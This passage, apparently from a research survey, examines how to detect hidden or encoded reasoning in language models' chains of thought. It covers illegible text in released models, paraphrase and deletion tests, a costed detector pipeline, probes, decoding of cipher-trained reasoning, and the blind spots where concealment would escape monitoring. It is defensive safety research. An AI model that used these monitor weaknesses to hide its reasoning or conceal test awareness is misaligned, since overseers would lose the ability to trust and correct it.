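| **Extra tokens** | 58 Friday | 94 Friday | 94 Friday | 94 Friday |
| **Its number of words** | 58 Friday | 94 Friday | Mostly Saturday | Mostly Saturday |

Replacing the original with "Nice weather." can't distinguish the effect of extra tokens from a word-count code, because both have two words. A researcher who used only that replacement would wrongly conclude that the content didn't matter. The three-word sentences do distinguish them, because a model that reads the number of words as the remainder should then answer Saturday, three days after Wednesday. A shift to one particular wrong answer is much better evidence of a code than a general loss of accuracy, which any clumsy edit could cause.

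In practice, a researcher would not know that the code was the number of words. They would need many replacements and paraphrases that differ in length, punctuation and word choice, and then look for a feature that predicts the answer. If they test enough features, some will match by chance, so they would have to confirm any candidate on new traces.

Another problem with irrelevant replacements is that models can often spot them. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) changed one step in a trace, told the model what kind of change they had made, and asked where it was. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, four open-weight models found an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but found deleted or paraphrased steps only a few percent of the time.

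If a model reacts to a strange sentence by checking its work or starting again, the answer may change for that reason alone, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the original content mattered. This may be uncommon. When Napa and colleagues did not warn models that the models' reasoning might have been edited, the models did no better than chance at reporting changes, but a model could still react to a change without reporting it.

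Borrowing a replacement sentence from the same model's other traces doesn't prevent the model from ignoring it. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that models ignored such sentences 27.6% of the time, slightly more often than handwritten ones and more than twice as often as sentences resampled at the same point. Resampling would give more natural replacements, but the researcher would have to discard those that help solve the task. The model may also rarely write an irrelevant remark at that point.

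For the packing puzzle, a researcher could replace one attempted packing with another that is equally reasonable and check whether the hidden count changes. An accurate paraphrase would keep the hidden number, and a remark about the weather would be obviously out of place. Swapping equally reasonable options could also work for other arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program, if the researcher knows which output to check.

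Testing one sentence at a time would still miss a value that the model stored in two places. A researcher could instead edit all the irrelevant-looking sentences together, and test smaller groups only if the answer changed. But a larger edit makes the text less familiar to the model, so the test needs a control that edits an equal amount of text the model is known not to need.

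## Unreadable and odd text in released models

Researchers had trained the models in the last section to write coded text. Released models sometimes write strange text without being trained to, and a detector that looks for irrelevant-looking text would probably flag this text first. There is little causal evidence on whether it affects the answer. The best-known example, gibberish from DeepSeek-R1, seems to have come mostly from how one company was running the model.

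### What newer models write

Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, showed "some increase in illegible thinking relative to other recent models", according to Anthropic's system card (quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*). Little of this text was completely incomprehensible. More often, the model compressed its reasoning so heavily that it was hard to follow, as Claude Mythos Preview had occasionally done.

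In July, a Reddit user posted what seemed to be raw reasoning from Claude Fable 5, which users normally see only as a tidied summary. *Fable 5解题解到破防，一句“啊啊啊”刷屏了*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reported that the model had written "DATA DATA DATA. GO.", "GRRR", "PHEW" and "I'M DROWNING — EMPIRICS!!!" while working on a programming contest problem. One commentator thought it had invented a private language. Another compared the text to the diary of a brilliant PhD student who badly needed sleep. The screenshots can't show which of them is right, because they don't show whether the model would have done worse without the outbursts.

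Researchers also disagree about what "legible" means. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies test whether a person can follow the text, while others test whether a weak model can use it to reject bad answers. A trace can pass the first test and fail the second if each sentence makes sense but the trace skips a step that only a strong model could fill in. Compressed reasoning is likely to have this problem, and a search for mismatches wouldn't find it because there is no irrelevant text to flag.

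OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It bases this on two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Base models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, and neither shows whether the text is readable. A model with more control over its reasoning could also use that control to write more clearly.

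### Gibberish that depended on the host

Much of the debate about unreadable reasoning has relied on a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then scored each trace for illegibility. About a fifth of the traces scored 7 or more, and many were complete gibberish.

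R1 is an open-weight model, so many companies can host it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found that all of Jose's requests in this experiment had gone to one host, Targon. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| **Average illegibility score** | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| **Traces scoring 3 or more** | 79.3% | 33% |
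| **Traces scoring 7 or more** | 20.3% | 0% |
| **Correct answers** | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| **Partially correct answers** | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| **Incorrect answers** | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Hard questions might cause both gibberish and wrong answers, so nostalgebraist also compared the hosts on the same questions. On questions where Targon's traces averaged a score of 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. These questions were harder than average, since Novita's overall error rate was only 28.8%. But difficulty doesn't explain the 30-percentage-point gap between the hosts.

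The exact fault is unknown. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, and DeepSeek no longer offered an official version for comparison. Jose replied that the repeat was convincing and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose also mentioned feedback that the judge had given some high scores to text that was readable but hard to follow. The results for Qwen models may depend less on the host, though Jose wasn't confident of that.

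Jose wrote that testing the model's ability on several hosts first would have been better. Anyone looking for hidden reasoning in an open-weight model should run this test first, because a damaged model can write text that looks like a code.

### Helpful compared with what?

Jose still thinks models may get some use out of unreadable text, even if readable text would have helped them more. The two ways to test this can give opposite answers.

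A researcher can remove the unreadable parts of a trace and have the model answer from what remains, which compares the unreadable text with no text. Or they can sample many traces for each question and check whether the more readable ones lead to correct answers more often. This compares the unreadable text with other text the model might have written.

Consider a hypothetical model that is right 40% of the time if it has to answer as soon as its text becomes unreadable, and 60% of the time if it continues, whether in gibberish or in clear English. Removing the gibberish lowers accuracy by 20 points, so the gibberish helps the model. Yet readability doesn't predict success across samples, because clear text works equally well. A developer could therefore select readable traces without losing accuracy. Until someone does, monitors will still have to deal with text that the model uses but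 people can't read.

Jose ran the sampling test with 100 traces for each of 100 questions. Overall, readable traces were hardly more likely to be correct than unreadable ones. On many individual questions, accuracy rose or fell with readability, but about five of the 100 would show such a link by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

The sampling test is also weak because it only finds correlations. If a model produces gibberish mainly when it is stuck, gibberish will tend to accompany wrong answers even if it helps a little. Stopping the model where the gibberish starts would test the gibberish's effect directly. nostalgebraist suspects that Targon's gibberish would prove useless by that test too, but did not run it.

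### The recurring words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, a blog post about chains of thought, doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, because a shorthand wouldn't need to repeat the same word several times in a row. The commenter thinks o3's language drifted because nothing in its training rewarded a humanlike style.

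Reinforcement learning could produce such drift even if the words are useless, because it reinforces every word of a successful attempt, including any that contributed nothing. A phrase that happened to appear in many successful attempts could therefore spread. OpenAI's later safety training also seems to have made o3's text more repetitive, which is hard to explain if the repeated words were a shorthand for solving problems.

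That argument is strongest for the loops of a single repeated word. Researchers disagree about the unusual text around them, which might still hold notes that o3 could use. Another impression from the same discussion is that reasoning text from before safety training resembles personal notes, which can be useful to the writer but almost unreadable to anyone else. Outsiders can't easily test either view because OpenAI doesn't publish o3's raw reasoning.

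Some people argue that odd language can't be necessary for strong reasoning, since later models surpassed o3 without it. Others reply that developers may have pushed those models towards readable English, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic accidentally exposed reasoning text to its reward code, as described earlier, which could have had this effect. New models may also learn to reason from the readable traces of older ones. This is a good reply, because it means readable text from Claude doesn't show what a model would write if its training rewarded only correct answers. But the reply doesn't show that such a model would write like o3.

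### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

Text that looks normal could also carry information in its wording. In 2025 Anthropic looked for this in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by training two copies of the model and comparing them, as it later did for Opus 4.6. It trained one copy on 10,000 correct mathematical traces and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's paraphrases of them. Each copy wrote its own reasoning when tested, so neither had to continue from text in an unfamiliar style.

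Interrupting a model's reasoning can hurt its performance even when none of the text is rewritten. In an exploratory test, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 7%.

The two copies did almost equally well on competition-style mathematics. The experimenters thought it safe to assume that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and later reasoning. On that assumption, information in the wording raised scores by at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points. Written reasoning as a whole raised them by more than 50 points.

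The true limit could be much higher than 7 points. That limit implies a gap of about 1.4 points, but each accuracy figure had a standard error of about 1 point. If the errors were independent, the real gap could plausibly have been about 4 points, which would raise the limit to around 20. The calculation also assumes that breaking a fifth of the links removes at least a fifth of the benefit, but a code that repeats its information might lose nothing. As with the Opus 4.6 test, a code might also survive paraphrasing, although the experimenters tried to prevent this by standardising the style and adding randomness to the rewriting.

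The experimenters also trained copies of a weaker base model. One learned to answer with no reasoning and another learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so extra tokens can't account for the benefit of the written reasoning. Deleting 5% of the words in the training traces reduced accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. The drop was about the same for original and paraphrased traces. If the original wording had contained a fragile code, deletions should have hurt the originals more, although the experimenters considered this result ambiguous.

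Together, the results make it unlikely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied heavily on a code in its wording when doing mathematics. They don't cover information in the meaning of the text, and they provide little evidence about tasks where a model has something to hide.

The sample traces also show that training can give a model a misleading habit in readable English. The original model often hesitated over correct work, with phrases like "Actually, hang on", which the paraphraser sometimes turned into "This is wrong." The copy trained on the paraphrases correctly gave the cosine and sine of 330°, then wrote "This is wrong. Let's try something different", which would lead a reader to assume it had found an error.

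### Telling the explanations apart

Odd text might be useful shorthand, a leftover from training with no function, a place for extra computation, or an attempt to hide reasoning. The table gives a test to distinguish each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Test | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Shorthand or leftover** | Delete the odd text | Accuracy falls only if it was shorthand |
| **Shorthand or extra computation** | Replace it with meaningless text of the same length | Accuracy falls only if it was shorthand |
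| **Leftover or extra computation** | Delete it, then add back increasing amounts of filler | Accuracy falls and then recovers only if the model was computing there |
| **Shorthand or concealment** | Compare equally hard tasks with and without something to hide | The text is odder on the tasks with something to hide only if the model was concealing it |
| **Leftover or concealment** | Delete it and check the outcome the model might want to hide | That outcome changes only if the text was concealing useful reasoning |
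| **Extra computation or concealment** | Replace it with meaningless text and check the same outcome | That outcome changes only if the text contained a hidden message or result |

These tests can't always single out one explanation, because more than one can apply. Concealment is a reason for writing unreadable text, while the other three explanations describe what the text does. A model could conceal its work by using shorthand, or by computing while it writes filler. If it writes filler, meaningless replacement text would work just as well, so the last test in the table would miss the concealment.

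A phrase's function can also change during training. It might begin as a leftover and later become useful because the model computes at those positions. Deleting it would then slightly reduce accuracy, but accuracy might also fall because text without the phrase is unfamiliar to the model. Briefly training a copy of the model on traces without the phrase could help separate these causes. If the loss persists, the phrase probably had a function. If it disappears, the loss may have come only from unfamiliarity, or the copy may have learned to work without the phrase.

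Claude Sonnet 5's compressed reasoning seems most naturally explained as shorthand, and o3's repeated words as a leftover of training. These judgements are based on how the text looks, because the tests in the table have not settled either case. The text could also provide extra computation in both cases, since many newer models benefit from filler. R1's gibberish fits none of the four explanations, which is a reason to rule out technical faults before running any of these tests.

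Concealment is the explanation with the least support. It requires a model to control its reasoning text, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the difficulty of this as a safety advantage in March 2026. That advantage may shrink if training continues to increase control. A model can also hide something more easily by leaving it out than by writing strangely. In tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of awareness of being tested, which the model did not always mention in its text.

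## Cost, false alarms and missed cases in a working detector

Anyone who builds a detector from these measurements has to decide which to run first, because the most informative ones take the most computation. The procedure below combines methods from different papers. Nobody appears to have tested the combination, so we can only estimate how much computation it needs and its error rate.

### From a whole trace to a few sentences

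The examiner first chooses an outcome to test, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem or whether a coding agent leaves a security hole. Relevance and causal weight both have to refer to that outcome. The detector then has five steps:

1. Screen the trace cheaply for places where the outcome becomes more or less likely. One way is to read the answer's probability at the end of each reasoning step, as Scalena and colleagues did.
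2. Have a judge rate how relevant each sentence near those places is to the outcome, and keep the sentences with low ratings.
3. Measure the causal weight of those sentences by comparing rollouts with and without them.
4. For sentences that change the outcome, also try irrelevant text of the same length and a paraphrase.
5. If the results suggest filler or a code, inspect the model's internal states at those sentences for values that the text doesn't show.

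In step 3, the examiner should try both deleting the sentence and having the model write a different one, because resampling alone gives zero weight to filler that a model always writes.

Step 2 requires only the raw reasoning text. Steps 3 and 4 also require a way to restart the model from a partial or edited trace. Step 5 and most of the low-compute screens require the model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore run the whole detector on an open-weight model.

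Ordinary customers can't do this with the leading closed models. Anthropic tells developers that they receive a summary of the reasoning, never the raw chain of thought. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), two providers also send customers' software an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning, which customers are not meant to read.

Moving or editing the reasoning is difficult too. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some Claude models accept an earlier block of reasoning only if everything before it is unchanged. Customers also couldn't write the opening of Claude's reply while extended thinking was on, according to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response*. An outside evaluator would need the developer to provide the raw traces and a way to continue from edited ones.

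### What a full test costs

Suppose an examiner skipped the first two steps and tested every sentence. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 rollouts per sentence, the model has to finish the trace 14,400 times. A rollout from the beginning writes nearly the whole trace and one from near the end writes very little, so the average is about half a trace, or 2,104 tokens:

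144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30 million tokens

The test generates about 7,200 times as many tokens as the original trace contains. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the trace would cost four cents to write and $300 to test. The ratio is half the number of sentences multiplied by the number of rollouts per sentence, so longer traces cost more to test per token. Reliably detecting a shift of ten percentage points takes about 390 rollouts per sentence, which raises the total to 118 million tokens.

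Screening avoids most of this computation. If only five sentences remain after step 2, the examiner can test each one in four versions (original, deleted, replaced and paraphrased), with 100 rollouts per version. That takes 2,000 rollouts, or about 4.2 million tokens, which is still 1,000 times the length of the trace.

The deletion method of Wei and colleagues takes less compute because the number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of pieces of text. For 144 sentences, the model would process about 600,000 input tokens, which is faster than generating that many because it can process them in parallel. When used as a screen, though, the method misses sentences that affect the answer only through the text the model generates after them.

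Searching for a change instead of checking every position also saves rollouts. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step after which a wrong trace had almost no chance of recovering. A binary search came within two steps of it in 80.4% of cases, using rollouts from an average of 6.6 points in each trace. With 100 rollouts at each point, the generated text would total about 330 times the length of a trace.

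That success rate is probably too high, because the search used the same rollouts that had defined the correct location. The steps were also at least 400 tokens long, so a result "within two steps" could be off by 800 tokens or more. A halving search works best when the probability changes once and stays changed. It could miss a hidden value that made an answer more likely if later text reversed the effect.

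### Predicting importance from internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes using probes instead of rollouts to predict how important each sentence is, which would take many orders of magnitude less computation. The abstract describes the accuracy as "reliable" but gives no figure, and it mentions no test on hidden reasoning.

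Nikankin and colleagues report that a similar probe, the classifier described earlier, was right at least 80% of the time. It could label a step as removable or essential before the model had written the next one. But they used only correct solutions to problems the model usually got wrong without written reasoning. They also left out labels for steps that fell between the two groups, so the probe may do worse on a complete trace.

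A probe with this accuracy could work as a first screen. Suppose five of 300 steps matter and the probe is right 80% of the time on both kinds of step. It would flag four of the five, along with 59 of the other 295. The examiner would then have 63 steps to test instead of 300, but would miss one important step in five. This is only a rough guide, because Nikankin and colleagues counted far more steps as essential, between 18% and 31% of the text they analysed.

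Hidden reasoning may be harder for a probe to find. A probe trained on honest mathematics learns what important steps look like inside the model in that setting, and a remark that stores a secret number may look different. A probe also reproduces the faults in its training labels. If those labels come from resampling, for example, it will learn to ignore filler that the model always writes. Researchers could check for both problems by running the probe on a model that has learned to hide a count in the packing puzzle.

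Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on two small Qwen3 models to find the step that made a solution wrong. No single probe did better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace. The models' internal states may still have contained the information, since the labels came from few rollouts and an average of five probes beat the rule in one of two versions. Two probes reading the same internal states also ranked two kinds of failure in opposite orders, so a probe's output depends heavily on how researchers train it.

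A larger predictor may do better. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a copy of the reasoning model to read one trace and predict how often the model would give the same answer again, and how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. On both tasks, the trained copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same traces, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation.

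This predictor did worse when the researchers withheld the reasoning text, so the trace contains information about the model's behaviour that ordinary reading misses. But it predicted the effect of removing parts of the prompt, while a detector needs to predict the effect of removing parts of the reasoning. Training one to do that would require many traces already tested with rollouts. Levy and colleagues ran the model ten times on each prompt and ten more times for each part they removed.

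### Why most flags would be false

Suppose an honest trace has 300 steps and 1.8% of them, or about 5.4, are consequential. Du and colleagues found that rate for Qwen3-1.7B with its longer reasoning mode off. Suppose also that the judge wrongly rates half of these steps as irrelevant. Each honest trace then raises 2.7 flags on average, and if the flags are independent, about 93% of honest traces raise at least one.

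Suppose also that the detector correctly flags 80% of the traces that contain hidden reasoning. In 10,000 traces, it would raise about 27,000 false flags. The table shows how many of the flags would be correct before and after further tests that cleared 99% of the false ones and none of the real ones.

| Traces with hidden reasoning | Real cases flagged per 10,000 traces | Correct flags | Correct flags after further tests |
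|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10** | 800 | 2.9% | 75% |
| **1 in 100** | 80 | 0.3% | 23% |
| **1 in 1,000** | 8 | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 0.8 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

If hidden reasoning occurred in one case in 1,000, an examiner would have to follow up about 35 flags that had survived every test to find one real case. For half of the remaining flags to be correct, the further tests would have to clear all but one in about 3,400 false flags.

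The lower rows seem more realistic for steganographic reasoning, which nobody had reported in a released model by September 2026. In Karpov's tests, the monitor caught the models that solved the hidden problem, and those that escaped it did so by not working on the problem. Computation at filler tokens may be much more common, but filler is also easier to recognise.

Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. A trace of 300 steps is typical of Qwen3-1.7B in its longer reasoning mode, where only about 0.5% of steps were consequential. At that rate, honest traces would raise 0.75 flags each on average, and just over half would raise at least one. With one true case per 1,000 traces, about 0.1% of flags would be correct, which is still far too few.

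The 80% success rate, however, is optimistic. If the screen, the judge, the rollouts and the edits each independently kept 80% of real cases, only 41% would pass all four.

A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more real cases. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) found this trade-off when blocking messages hidden in text. Rewriting every text blocked nearly all the messages, but rewriting only the texts flagged by a detector tuned to avoid false alarms blocked almost none. With a more sensitive detector, rewriting altered about a third of clean texts.

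### Following up a flag with internal states

An examiner who finds text that behaves like a code still has to work out what it says. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Ching Fang and Samuel Marks tested whether they could do this using a model's internal states. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason in the Rot13 cipher but answer in English, then asked it 50 questions about US state capitals. In one, they asked for the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, without naming Sally Ride.

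They applied the logit lens, the method Brauer and colleagues used to read values at filler tokens. As the model wrote each ciphered word, its later middle layers often represented the English word. The match was best at around layer 58 of 80. The full procedure had three steps:

1. Use the logit lens to get the most likely word at each position, and drop repeats.
2. Give the resulting string of words to a small model and ask it to reconstruct a readable paragraph.
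3. Have a larger model compare the paragraph with the true reasoning and score the similarity from 0 to 10.

For a question about the birthplace of the US president in 1905, the first step produced text like "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". The text also contained "Roosevelt", "New York" and "Albany", so a reader could follow most of the reasoning. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging nearby layers barely helped, but keeping only the words that the logit lens identified with high confidence improved the scores significantly.

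The procedure doesn't need the key to the cipher, but Fang and Marks used the true text to find that layer 58 worked best. An auditor without the key would have to try several layers and judge which output made the most sense.

They also searched for a particular idea. They recorded the model's internal states for a name such as "Sally Ride", subtracted the average for random words, and looked for similar states in the ciphered trace. The similarity peaked near mentions of that person. An auditor could search the same way for something concerning, such as a plan to leave a security hole, though a plan may be harder to represent than a name.

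Rot13 is an easy case because every ciphered word has one English equivalent. Fang and Marks warn that their training method made only small changes to an English-language model, which may still have been using English internally. A code that emerged through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English at all. Readers can also easily see that rot13 text is encoded, so the experiment tested decoding, not detection. When the cover text is ordinary English, the logit lens may mostly return words from that text.

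Anthropic has since published a method that turns a model's internal states into English sentences, but Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that those sentences can contain false claims. An examiner should therefore confirm a decoded value by changing it inside the model and checking whether the answer changes to match.

### Cases the detector would miss

A detector that tests one sentence at a time will miss information spread over many sentences. Suppose 20 idle remarks each raise the chance of an answer by two percentage points. In this case, testing the remarks as a block is more sensitive and takes far fewer rollouts. Detecting the effect of one remark takes about 9,800 rollouts with it and 9,800 without it, while detecting the combined effect of 40 points takes about 25 of each.

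Gradual effects are also common in ordinary reasoning. Du and colleagues studied responses in which Qwen3-1.7B used its longer reasoning mode and got a wrong answer. The chance of that answer had climbed gradually in 59% of these responses and suddenly in 24%. A gradual climb alone is therefore no reason for suspicion, and an examiner still has to test the irrelevant-looking sentences as a block and compare the result with a control edit of the same size.

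If the block does matter, the examiner can look for the part that matters by deleting one half at a time. This fails if both halves contain a copy of the same value, because neither deletion changes the answer. The examiner can instead delete the whole block and then restore one half at a time. Restoring either half brings the answer back if both contain the value, but not if each contains only part of it.

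The judge in step 2 misses hidden text that looks relevant, so it would miss the packing puzzle. The examiner could drop the relevance test and investigate every consequential step, but this would double the false flags from 2.7 to 5.4 per trace. The steganographic gap that Anwar and colleagues proposed is a better option because it doesn't depend on how relevant the text looks, but it applies only to the whole trace.

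Some hidden reasoning affects what a model does without affecting its answer. For example, a coding agent might write a program that passes every test but contains a security hole. Rollouts can measure this, because the method of Du and colleagues works with any yes-or-no outcome. But the examiner has to think of the outcome first. If a sentence raises the chance of a security hole from 1% to 3%, detecting the change reliably takes about 760 rollouts with the sentence and 760 without it, and each one needs a working copy of the agent's files and tools.

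The examiner can reuse the same rollouts to check several outcomes with little extra compute, but each additional outcome raises the chance of a false alarm.

The detector misses hidden computation that needs no extra text, because there is nothing to delete. A model can also do hidden work while writing sentences it needs anyway, and those sentences will look relevant and have a high causal weight for ordinary reasons. No test based on editing text can separate the hidden work from the ordinary work, so the examiner has to rely on the model's internal states.

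The detector may still work on tasks that are too hard for the model to do silently. To check whether a suspected hidden task is one of these, an evaluator can ask the model to do it openly but without written reasoning. If the model consistently fails, it probably needs to store intermediate results in its text, where the detector can look for them. Models like GPT-6 Astra, which solved long competition problems without writing any steps, can do more and more tasks without written reasoning.

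### Audits, training runs and live use

The detector could serve three purposes, which differ in how many traces it has to handle and how quickly.

| Use | Traces to test | Steps that are affordable | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditing a sample** | Hundreds | All five | The sample may contain no real cases |
| **Tracking a model during training** | The same prompts at each checkpoint | Tests on whole traces, then all five if something changes | The training may teach the model to evade the detector |
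| **Live monitoring** | Every trace | Probes, with further tests on very few traces | False alarms and delay |

If one trace in 1,000 contains hidden reasoning, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including any. An auditor should instead choose tasks where the model has a reason to hide something and compare them with similar tasks where it has none. Harmless flags should be about equally common in both groups, so a higher flag rate in the first group would be evidence of hidden reasoning, even if the auditor couldn't tell which flags were real.

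The auditor can reliably detect only a fairly large excess, about 0.3 flags per trace with 500 traces in each group and 2.7 false flags per trace. If each trace with hidden reasoning added 0.8 flags on average, about 36% of the traces in the first group would need to contain hidden reasoning to produce that excess. Testing all 1,000 traces with the screened procedure would take about 4.2 billion tokens and cost $42,000 at the price assumed above.

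**Tracking during training.** A developer can compare a model with its own earlier versions, so a steady rate of harmless flags matters less. Liu and colleagues suggest computing their three scores during training runs, which takes little compute because the model only has to read a few edited versions of each trace. The scores can't show which sentence is responsible, but the developer could run the full detector when they change.

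The checks have to be frequent, because Liu and colleagues found that the paraphrase signal can fade as training continues. Developers also have to avoid using the results in the training reward. A model rewarded for triggering fewer flags could learn to make its hidden text look relevant.

Probes are fast enough to monitor every trace live. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added them to Gemini models in public use, although not to detect hidden reasoning. Checking the traces that probes flag takes far more computation. If testing a trace takes 1,000 times as many tokens as the trace contains, testing 1% of traces would take ten times as many tokens as the model's normal work. An agent might also act before the tests finished.

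To keep the extra computation to a tenth of that in normal use, the probe could flag only one trace in 10,000 for examination. For a service with a million traces a day, that would be 100 traces. If one trace in 1,000 contained hidden reasoning, there would be 1,000 such traces a day, and at least 900 would go unexamined even if the probe never raised a false alarm.
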